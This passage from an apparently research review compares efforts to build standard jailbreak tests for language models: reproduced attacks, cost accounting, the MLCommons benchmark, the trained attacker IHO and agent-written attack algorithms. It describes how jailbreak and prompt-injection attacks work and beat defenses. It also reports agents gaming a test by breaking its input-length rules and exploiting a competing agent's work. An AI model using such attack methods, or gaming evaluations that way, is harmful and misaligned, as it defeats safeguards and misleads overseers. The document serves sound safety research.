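They reproduced 30 attacks, 22 of them with help from the original code. On average, the new success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, because results that were too high mostly canceled out results that were too low. Ignoring direction, the average error was 5.7 points, and six of the 30 attacks were off by more than 10. One attack succeeded 88% of the time instead of the published 68%, and another succeeded 56% of the time instead of 72%.

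The repair step also raises the mean, because it applies only to attacks that do too badly. According to Fang and colleagues, the step reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the mean for all 30 attacks would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates instead of slightly above them.

If the goal is to reproduce a published attack, a success rate above the published one is still an error. The largest excess came partly from better retries, which make the attack more useful for finding weaknesses but also change it into a different attack. The published rates aren't a perfect standard either, because for three attacks people judged the original responses and GPT-4o judged the new ones.

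Two programs can also have similar success rates without working the same way, especially when both succeed almost every time. Fang and colleagues therefore checked a few attacks more closely. In one check, the original and the copy succeeded on the same two of three requests. A manual review of four attacks found small discrepancies but no serious mismatch. These checks are encouraging, but they cover only a few of the 30 attacks.

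Results can be much worse when the original code isn't available. On five attacks, the agents' programs succeeded 66.5% of the time on average when the agents had only the paper, and 86.3% when they also had the code. The published average was 77.0%. For one complicated attack, having the code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points. A suite built this way could therefore include a badly weakened version of an attack whose designers never released their code.

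### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with the same requests and the same judge. Success rates varied widely between attacks. On GPT-5.1, the average ASR was 29.5%, but six attacks never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B looked the safest, with an average of 9.1%, and half of the attacks never succeeded against it. But one attack, which has the model reconstruct a disguised request in several steps, succeeded 82% of the time, so a suite without that attack would have missed the model's worst weakness.

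The best type of attack also depended on the model. Attacks that use the target's replies to improve their inputs succeeded 71.5% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many random variants. On GPT-5.1, attacks using random variants did better, succeeding 50.9% of the time compared with 26.8% for those using the target's replies. This suggests that a small suite chosen for its results on older models could be a poor test of newer ones.

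GPT-4o was the only judge behind all of these figures, and it was also one of the ten models attacked. Each attack used the settings from its own paper, so some had more attempts than others.

Jailbreak Foundry runs its attacks afresh on each model, but Fang and colleagues classify only six of the 30 as using the model's replies to improve their inputs, and 16 as producing a single input without any search. The system also doesn't yet support attacks that need a model's weights, such as GCG.

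Jailbreak Foundry does more to keep a suite current than to keep its scores comparable. Fang and colleagues plan to add numbered releases, with tests to check that old attacks behave as before.

### Counting what an attack costs

Jailbreak Foundry uses each paper's own settings, so an attack may rank higher only because it had more attempts. Text has no natural limit like the one on pixel changes, so a fair comparison has to account for the effort each attack takes.

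*AdversariaLLM* (2025) introduced a toolbox with 12 attack algorithms and a companion package of 13 judges. To measure the effort an attack takes, the software records how many times the attack runs the model, how long it takes, and how many arithmetic operations it needs. Unlike running time, the number of operations doesn't depend on the hardware.

The toolbox also separates the effort of finding an attack input from the effort of sampling responses to it, a distinction that a single combined count would hide. Suppose one attack searches for an hour to find an input that works on the first try, while another needs no search but succeeds only once in a thousand tries. If a company blocks users after repeated refusals, the first attack is more dangerous, provided the attacker can do the search on another model. If the attacker runs the target on their own computer, nobody will block them,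 so only the total effort matters.

By default, the software tests the attack's input after every step of the search instead of only at the end. Researchers can then compare two attacks at the same budget, even if the original papers ran them for different lengths.

Measuring effort can also separate models that a simple test would treat as equally unsafe. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives similar results in dollars. Its testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300.

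A cost measure would also let maintainers add new attacks without making a model's old score meaningless. If the score is the cost of the cheapest known jailbreak, a new attack can only lower it, much like the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench. However, models that testers have studied for longer would tend to look weaker, and falling computer prices would lower every model's score.

Equal budgets don't make scores comparable if two programs implement the same attack differently. GCG searches over tokens, but a user can only type text, which the model may split into different tokens from the ones GCG chose. The attack then appears to work in the laboratory but can't be reproduced through a chat window. *AdversariaLLM* reports that earlier software missed some of these impossible inputs in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs. Fixing this and related bugs raised GCG's measured success by up to 28%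 on the same model and requests. Correcting a bug may therefore change the scores as much as adding a new attack.

The toolbox runs its search algorithms from scratch on each model and stores enough detail for others to repeat the run. It supports only models with public weights and doesn't yet handle separate defenses such as SmoothLLM. It also leaves the choice of attacks and budget to researchers, so it can be used to run a standard test but doesn't define one.

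*TeleAI-Safety* (2025) is meant to be both current and comparable, so it combines a modular set of attacks, defenses and judges with a standard benchmark that has its own test set. Fang and colleagues list it among the projects that still need engineers to add each new attack by hand.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons has already had to choose between updating a test and keeping its scores comparable. *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues) presented a draft in October 2025, and Maple and colleagues published version 1.0 a year later.

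Both versions compare each model with itself. The model first answers harmful requests as they stand, then the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe responses without an attack (%) − safe responses under attack (%)

Measuring how much a model's unsafe responses increase under attack separates the effect of the jailbreaks from unsafe behavior that was already there. But the increase can be misleading if read alone. A model whose unsafe responses rise from 40% to 42% has a smaller increase than one whose unsafe responses rise from 1% to 10%, although the second is much safer under attack. The benchmark therefore grades jailbreak resistance by comparing a model's unsafe responses under attack with those of a reference model.

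Version 1.0 covers attacks that consist of a single text message. It uses 264 requests (24 for each of 11 kinds of harm) and eight models with public weights. Maple and colleagues chose the models by a fixed rule based on recent downloads, so that nobody could pick them to produce a particular result.

They chose the attacks from published research, reports from practitioners, and community submissions. They sorted attacks into eight categories by how they work, such as role-play or encoding, and included at least one from each. For every attack, they tried different published settings on about 15 practice requests and kept the most successful setting. They then dropped one of the 12 attacks because the judge could not score it properly, which left one category without results.

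The judge rates each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other whether it gives real help. For most kinds of harm, a response that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe.

Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for violent crimes, from 1.56% to 16.67%. Role-play and similar templates were the most successful category of attack, with 35.7% unsafe responses. These figures are averages over attacks, not worst cases.

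The gap was far smaller than in the draft version, as this table of the text results shows.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Requests | 1,200 | 264 |
| Unsafe responses without an attack | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Unsafe responses under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Resilience Gap | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Unsafe responses that the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
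| Safe responses that the judge flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |

Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models had become much safer in a year, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result. Running both versions on the same few models would have shown how much of the difference came from the test.

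The judge's error rates are also hard to interpret. If it had wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in the benchmark, it would have called at least 37.9% of all responses unsafe, but the share was only 18.65% even under attack. The responses used to measure the judge's errors must therefore have been harder to classify than those in the benchmark, so these error rates can't be used to correct the results.

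Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. They may have recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have failed to understand the models' answers. Maple and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

Progress has also been slower than planned. MLCommons had expected to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with more languages, more types of input and a more accurate judge. Version 1.0 came out in October and covered only text, though it did name the models it tested, as promised.

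### Should the attacks be secret?

MLCommons doesn't publish its attacks, the rewritten requests or its code. It also keeps the judge's instructions and component models secret, so that developers can't tune a model to fool the judge. It publishes the scoring rules, each model's grade and overall gap, and results for each kind of harm averaged over all the models. Approved auditors and researchers can see more, and one member organization has reviewed the attack code.

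Keeping this benchmark's inputs secret is a reasonable precaution. The team prepares every input in advance and doesn't adapt it to the target, so a developer who had the list could train a model to refuse everything on it. A new release with different attacks would refresh a static test set, as Jailbreak Distillation does.

The protection is only partial because the original requests come from a public practice set, although MLCommons plans to switch to a private one. The attacks are also based mostly on public work, so developers can train against the same techniques without seeing the test. Such training might make a model safer, but it might also teach the model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless messages. A model that did this would score well on the benchmark, which doesn't test harmless requests rewritten in the same way.

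Secrecy also limits which models MLCommons can test. Sending the inputs to a company's chatbot would reveal them to the company, which is one reason version 1.0 covers only models with public weights. For the draft, Goel and colleagues said they were describing the attacks privately to the owners of the models they had tested, who had the most reason to train against those attacks. The newer policy is to tell developers only in general terms how a model failed.

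Secrecy prevents most researchers from repeating the test or looking for mistakes in it. *AdversariaLLM* shows how much this matters, since its bugs were in public software and still affected the results of many runs. A similar bug in private code could easily last longer. Maple and colleagues did disclose one mistake. They had used a version of one of the eight models to create an attack and choose settings, which may have made that model look weaker than it is.

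Publishing each set of attacks once it has been replaced would let outsiders check old results without spoiling the current test. But MLCommons also withholds the attacks because they could help people do harm, and some would still work after the benchmark stopped using them.

Designers of image defenses have had AutoAttack's code since 2020, but it has never needed secrecy because an algorithm that computes new inputs for each model is much harder to memorize than a fixed list. Designers can still fit a defense too narrowly to a published algorithm, as R2D2's narrow resistance to GCG showed.

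## Can an automated attacker that learns from its target be the standard?

R2D2's designers could train it to resist GCG because GCG always searches the same way. An attacker that learns from each target should be harder to prepare for, and several groups have tried to build one that anyone can run.

### A borrowed name

The name AutoAttack was applied to language models before they had a comparable test. In *AutoJailbreak*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave that name to a pair of jailbreak attacks and proposed their whole framework as the minimal test for new attacks and defenses. The proposal resembles that of Croce and Hein, whom *AutoJailbreak* doesn't cite.

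Lu and colleagues sorted existing black-box attacks into two families: genetic algorithms, such as AutoDAN, and attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request, such as PAIR. For each family, they identified which parts of earlier attacks later ones had improved, and combined the best parts into a new attack.

Lu and colleagues call both of their new attacks ensembles, but AutoAttack is an ensemble in a different sense. It runs complete attacks and counts a success if any of them works, so it can't do worse than its best member. An attack assembled from parts of other attacks can do worse than the attacks it draws on. Lu and colleagues tested each new attack on eight models, alongside two older attacks from the same family, and one of the older attacks did better in 5 of the 16 comparisons. On GPT-4, for example, the new genetic attack succeeded on 65.6% of the 96 requests,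 while GPTFuzzer, which supplied some of its parts, succeeded on 77.1%.

A better rewriting model may explain some of the new attack's gains over PAIR and TAP. PAIR and TAP used GPT-3.5 to rewrite requests, while the new attack used the target model itself, or GPT-4 if the target refused to rewrite them. The gains were largest on GPT-4, where success rose from 30.2% to 80.2%, and on Claude, where it rose from 3.1% to 39.6%. GPT-4 rewrote the requests in both cases.

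The scoring was also weak. When Lu and colleagues checked their judge, it detected only 65% of the successful jailbreaks. Like AutoAttack, *AutoJailbreak* aims to be a ready-made minimum test, but it lacks the worst-case rule and reliable scoring that made AutoAttack work.

### Six requirements for an attack

Two years later, Limbach and colleagues wrote in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that jailbreak research still had no equivalent of AutoAttack. They set out six requirements for a reliable attack:

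- **Access.** The attack should need only the target's replies, because most people can't see the weights of commercial models.
- **Transferability.** An attack developed on some models and requests should also work on others.
- **Adaptability.** The attack should use the target's responses to adjust itself, even if filters surround the model.
- **Applicability.** Running it should take little manual work or engineering, and few enough queries that the company doesn't notice and block the attacker.
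- **Efficiency.** The total cost should be low, including any training, sampling and judging.
- **Harmfulness.** The attack should obtain seriously harmful responses, not borderline ones, and should keep improving with more computation.

AutoAttack would not meet all of these. Three of its four attacks need gradients, and it doesn't need transferability because it attacks every classifier afresh. The list describes an attack that works on commercial chatbots, which is harder than attacking classifiers. It omits repeatability, which a standard also needs. AutoAttack's scores hardly change from run to run, but Limbach and colleagues report a single success rate for each attack and model in their main comparison, with no measure of how much it would vary if they trained their attacker again.

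### "Adaptive" and "adapting"

Limbach and colleagues think adaptive attacks are too laborious to serve as a standard, because someone has to design a new one for each defense. Their adaptability requirement instead calls for an "adapting" attack, which adjusts itself using signals from the target and doesn't require anyone to understand the defense.

AutoAttack's components already adapted in the sense of learning from their target. Square Attack learns from the classifier's scores, but it still missed many of the adversarial examples that Tramèr and colleagues found by studying the k-Winners-Take-All defense. Feedback can show that an input failed without showing why. An attack on MELON that already learned from feedback also did better once it had the details of the defense.

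An adaptive attack can also be too narrow. *AutoPI* (2026), which introduces an automated attacker for prompt injection, points out that a test can overstate robustness if it leaves out a technique, even if it adapts well within the techniques it uses. The attack that Limbach and colleagues built writes only 32 tokens at a time, so it can't detect that a model can be jailbroken through a long conversation.

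### How IHO works

Limbach and colleagues call their attack Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). An attacker model writes inputs for a set of harmful requests, the target responds, and a judge scores each response for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write inputs like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write inputs like the low-scoring ones. The improved attacker writes a new batch, and the cycle repeats. IHO uses only the target's replies, so it runs the same way whether or not the target has filters.

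Researchers can train IHO against the model they want to test, which makes it an adaptive attack. They can also train it on one model and use it on another. This avoids retraining, but the attacker then learns nothing from the new target. It draws inputs from the same distribution for every target, so this kind of test is more like a static test set.

### Results on open models

Limbach and colleagues trained IHO on 60 of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors and held back the other 40 to test it on new requests. They compared it with six other attacks, including GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and Jailbreak-R1, which is also a trained attacker. Each attack had 512 attempts per behavior, and PAIR also ran with its usual smaller budget. A behavior counted as broken if the StrongREJECT judge scored any response above 0.8.

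The table shows attack success rates in percent. "Best other" is the most successful of the other attacks in each test, so the attack compared with IHO varies from row to row.

| Target | Best other, training behaviors | IHO, training behaviors | Best other, held-out behaviors | IHO, held-out behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 85 | 88 | 80 | 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 87 | 88 | 97 |
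| Qwen 2.5 7B with a detector | 38 | 55 | 55 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73 | 73 | 72 | 80 |
| Circuit Breakers | 32 | 62 | 25 | 72 |
| Circuit Breakers with a detector | 13 | 35 | 20 | 57 |
| Latent adversarial training | 22 | 55 | 38 | 45 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 42 | 57 | 45 | 53 |

IHO is about as good as the best older attack on models with no added defense, but its advantage is much larger on defended models, which matter most for a test of defenses. Jailbreak-R1 had the highest success rate on the smaller Qwen model's training behaviors, at 92%, but its success rate on Circuit Breakers was only 13%.

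IHO also did better on the held-out behaviors than on the training behaviors for six of the eight targets, so it had not simply memorized its training requests. Limbach and colleagues think the held-out behaviors were slightly easier. There were only 40 of them, so some of IHO's leads amount to just a few requests, including about three on each of the two adversarially trained models.

The limit of 512 attempts doesn't include training. The settings in the paper's appendix imply roughly 1,500 extra queries to the target for each training behavior, which makes the comparison on those behaviors too favorable to IHO. The extra queries matter less for the held-out behaviors, because researchers can train the attacker once and then use it on any number of requests.

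Once trained, IHO took about 11 attempts per behavior to reach a 30% success rate, compared with 71 for Jailbreak-R1 and 416 for PAIR with the larger budget. A company that bans users after repeated refusals would therefore have fewer chances to stop it.

Even so, 62% on Circuit Breakers probably understates the defense's weakness. Nasr and colleagues reported 100% in 2025, though with different requests and scoring. Limbach and colleagues credit that earlier attack with the most harmful results but don't consider it a practical standard, because it has no public code, requires a lot of computation, and depends on proprietary models. They have released IHO's code and trained attackers, so other researchers can at least run the same test.

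### A commercial target

The most realistic test was on GLM-5.3-Flash, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Z.ai serves with an undisclosed content filter. Each attack had 128 attempts per behavior. IHO succeeded 85.0% of the time after training on GLM itself, and 92.5% after training only on the larger Qwen model. Jailbreak-R1 reached 22.5%, and Inpainting, the untrained attack that IHO starts from, reached 27.5%.

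The best result on GLM therefore came from an attacker that had never learned from GLM. Limbach and colleagues suggest that Qwen was easier to learn from because the attacker had more early successes against it. The percentages are consistent with a test on the 40 held-out behaviors, in which case the two versions of IHO differ by only three requests. The result shows that IHO can beat a commercial filter, but it is weak evidence of how much adapting to one helps.

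Attackers trained on weakly protected models, however, did badly against well-protected ones. The reverse was also true, apparently because attackers trained on strong defenses wrote inputs that were needlessly cautious for weak ones. Limbach and colleagues conclude that when models differ greatly in robustness, a single trained attacker can't replace training on each defense. A standard test would then have to include that training.

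It would also need the company's cooperation, whereas anyone can run AutoAttack on a classifier from RobustBench without a company's permission. Limbach and colleagues had planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for this kind of work. For similar reasons, they did not attack Anthropic's models.

### Training on the judge

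StrongREJECT provided the training signal for IHO and also scored the main results. An attacker trained and scored by the same judge can raise its score by obtaining more harmful responses or by finding responses that the judge overrates.

To measure the judge's errors, one of the paper's authors labeled samples of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, without knowing which attack or defense had produced them. The largest error was for Inpainting on Circuit Breakers, where relabeling lowered the success rate from 36.7% to 11.7%. The paper's warning that judges can overstate success by up to 213% comes from this case. Inpainting is the untrained attack, not IHO, but the result shows how unreliable the judge can be on Circuit Breakers.

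For the other results, Limbach and colleagues estimated a corrected success rate:

corrected rate = average over behaviors of [ 1 − (1 − p)^K ]

Here p is the share of an attack's flagged responses that are actually harmful, and K is the number of flagged responses for one behavior. If p is 40%, a behavior with one flagged response counts as 0.4 of a success, and a behavior with five counts as 0.92. After this correction, IHO's success rate dropped, especially on Circuit Breakers, but stayed clearly above Inpainting's.

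The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. An attacker trained on the judge's scores might find one kind of response that the judge overrates and elicit it dozens of times for the same request. All of those responses could be harmless, yet the formula would count the request as an almost certain success. The corrected rate may therefore be too high, especially for IHO. Limbach and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated and that the corrected rate is not a guaranteed lower bound.

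They also rescored the held-out behaviors with HarmBench's classifier, which was not used in training. On Circuit Breakers, IHO led Inpainting by 72% to 25% under StrongREJECT, but by 60% to 50% under HarmBench's classifier. With the detector added, the lead shrank from 37 points to 5. On the two adversarially trained models, the lead hardly changed. IHO's improvement on those two models is therefore fairly convincing, but the size of its improvement on Circuit Breakers depends heavily on the judge.

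IHO's success rate also depends on the score above which an attack counts as a success. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8, its success rate on the training behaviors is 100% for seven of the eight targets and 98% for the other. On Circuit Breakers, the rate rises from 62% to 100%.

Limbach and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require choosing a threshold, because it averages the expected success over every possible threshold and every number of attempts up to the maximum. Suppose one attack gets four responses that each score 0.49, while another gets one that scores 0.51 and three that score zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the first attack fails and the second succeeds. The new measure gives them 0.49 and 0.32, which better reflects how close the first came to succeeding every time. On Circuit Breakers, IHO scores 0.79 and the next best attack scores 0.58. The measure still depends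 on the judge, so it can't correct for responses the judge overrates.

One side experiment shows how training on a judge can go wrong. When Limbach and colleagues trained PAIR's attacker with IHO's procedure, its success rate rose on every model they tested except Circuit Breakers. On that model, the rate fell even though the average harm score on the training behaviors rose from 0.07 to 0.31. They suspect the attacker had learned to ask for milder things, which the model provided more often.

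Other researchers avoid scoring an attack with the judge it trained on. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), which introduces another attack that learns from a judge's feedback, reports success rates from two judges that none of the compared attacks used during their search. HarmBench has a separate judge for the same purpose. A standard based on IHO could easily adopt this rule, although the training and scoring judges may still make some of the same mistakes.

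Prompt injection can be easier to score, because a program can check whether an agent carried out the attacker's instruction. *AutoDojo* provides a ready-made test for this setting that adapts to its target. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five defenses kept the success rate of stored attacks close to zero, but *AutoDojo*'s attacks got past all of them except Progent. *AutoDojo*'s attacks worked considerably better when the user's request was vague.

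### Can AI agents write the adaptive attack?

IHO replaces the expert with trial and error. An AI agent that can read a defense's code might instead do what the expert does, which would make it practical to run truly adaptive attacks on every defense.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti et al., 2025) tested whether agents could break defenses for image classifiers. It has 75 defenses, of which 51 use code from published research and 24 come from a self-study course that rewrote known defenses to make them easy to analyze. The agent gets the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images altered by no more than a set amount. A program checks whether they fool the classifier, so no judge is needed.

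The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the research defenses. Claude Opus 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well on the exercises, breaking 79% and 75% of them, but Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses and Sonnet only 13%.

An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents failed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 research defenses into a form it could attack and obtained gradients for 22, but broke only 11. It often failed because of old or messy code. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. When a defense masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix, which an adaptive attack on such a defense requires.

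These results are from 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The cost was already low, between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

The benchmark counts a defense as broken if the attack reduces its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. This works for comparing agents, but a "broken" defense may still be as robust as its designers claimed. AutoAttack cuts the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model almost in half, so the model would barely avoid being counted as broken, even though its robustness claim held up well.

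*Claudini* (2026) uses an agent to write general algorithms for attacking language models, instead of having it attack one defense at a time. The agent starts with more than 30 published algorithms related to GCG and their results. It proposes a new algorithm, tests it with a fixed amount of computation, studies the result and repeats this for about 100 rounds. The researchers then test the best algorithms on requests that the agent hasn't seen.

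One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that decides whether messages are safe. On 40 new requests about weapons of mass destruction, the best published algorithm got past it 47.5% of the time. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. The two algorithms worked quite differently, but their results differed by only two requests. The similar scores are mildly encouraging for repeatability, although two runs are very few.

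The other target was the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The attacker had to make the model output a single chosen word. The best agent-written algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published one. The comparison was demanding because the researchers had also tuned the published algorithms' settings automatically.

*Claudini* presents this method as an automated form of adaptive attack and argues that it should be the minimum test for any defense. The MetaSecAlign result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the method is adaptive. The agents had developed the attack algorithms on three unrelated models, by trying to make them output random text, and had never worked on MetaSecAlign. They produced a better fixed attack algorithm. The AI coding assistants in *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, which read each defense's code before attacking it,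 came much closer to what Tramèr and colleagues mean by adaptive attacks.

The agents also depended heavily on earlier human work. Most of their progress came from combining published algorithms and tuning the settings. When the researchers gave Opus 4.6 only GCG and internet access, the lowest loss it reached was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection. *Claudini* treats its results as a lower bound on what agents can do, since a setup that let them test smaller ideas might lead to more original algorithms. *AutoRISE* (2026) gives a coding agent more freedom by letting it restructure the whole program that generates jailbreaks. It also rewards varied and novel attacks as well as successful ones.

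Agents that write attacks also need supervision. Late in one *Claudini* run, Claude ran out of legitimate improvements and started gaming the test, for example by using longer inputs than the rules allowed. This improved its results in training but not on new requests. In another run, an agent using GPT-5.5 noticed a competing agent on the same computers and tried to build on its solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and went back to an earlier point. An agent that broke the threat model without being caught could make a sound defense look broken, as the bug did in the first evaluation of Ensemble everything everywhere.

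A defense's score would also depend on which agent tested it. On the smaller version of MetaSecAlign, Kimi K2.6's best algorithm succeeded 92% of the time and Opus 4.6's best succeeded 84%. Researchers could avoid this by running the best agent-written algorithms, unchanged, on every model. But these algorithms need gradients, so researchers can't use them to test a commercial chatbot directly.

The table compares these candidates with AutoAttack.

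| Property | AutoAttack | *AutoJailbreak* | IHO | *AutoAdvExBench* agents | *Claudini* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Image classifiers | Chatbots | Chatbots, with or without filters | Image classifiers | Language models with public weights |
| Settings fixed in advance | Yes | Mostly, but the helper model varies | Yes | No, the agent writes the attack | Only after the agent has finished |
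| New search against each model | Yes | Yes | Only if retrained | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case over several attacks for each input | Yes | No | No, one attack with many attempts | No | No |
| Known cost | Fixed maximum for each image | Limited number of rounds | Fixed number of attempts, plus training | No limit, but reported | Fixed computation for each attack, plus the agent's work |
| Scoring without a judge | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, in the tests above |
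| Uses knowledge of how the defense works | No | No | No | Yes, from the code | Very little |
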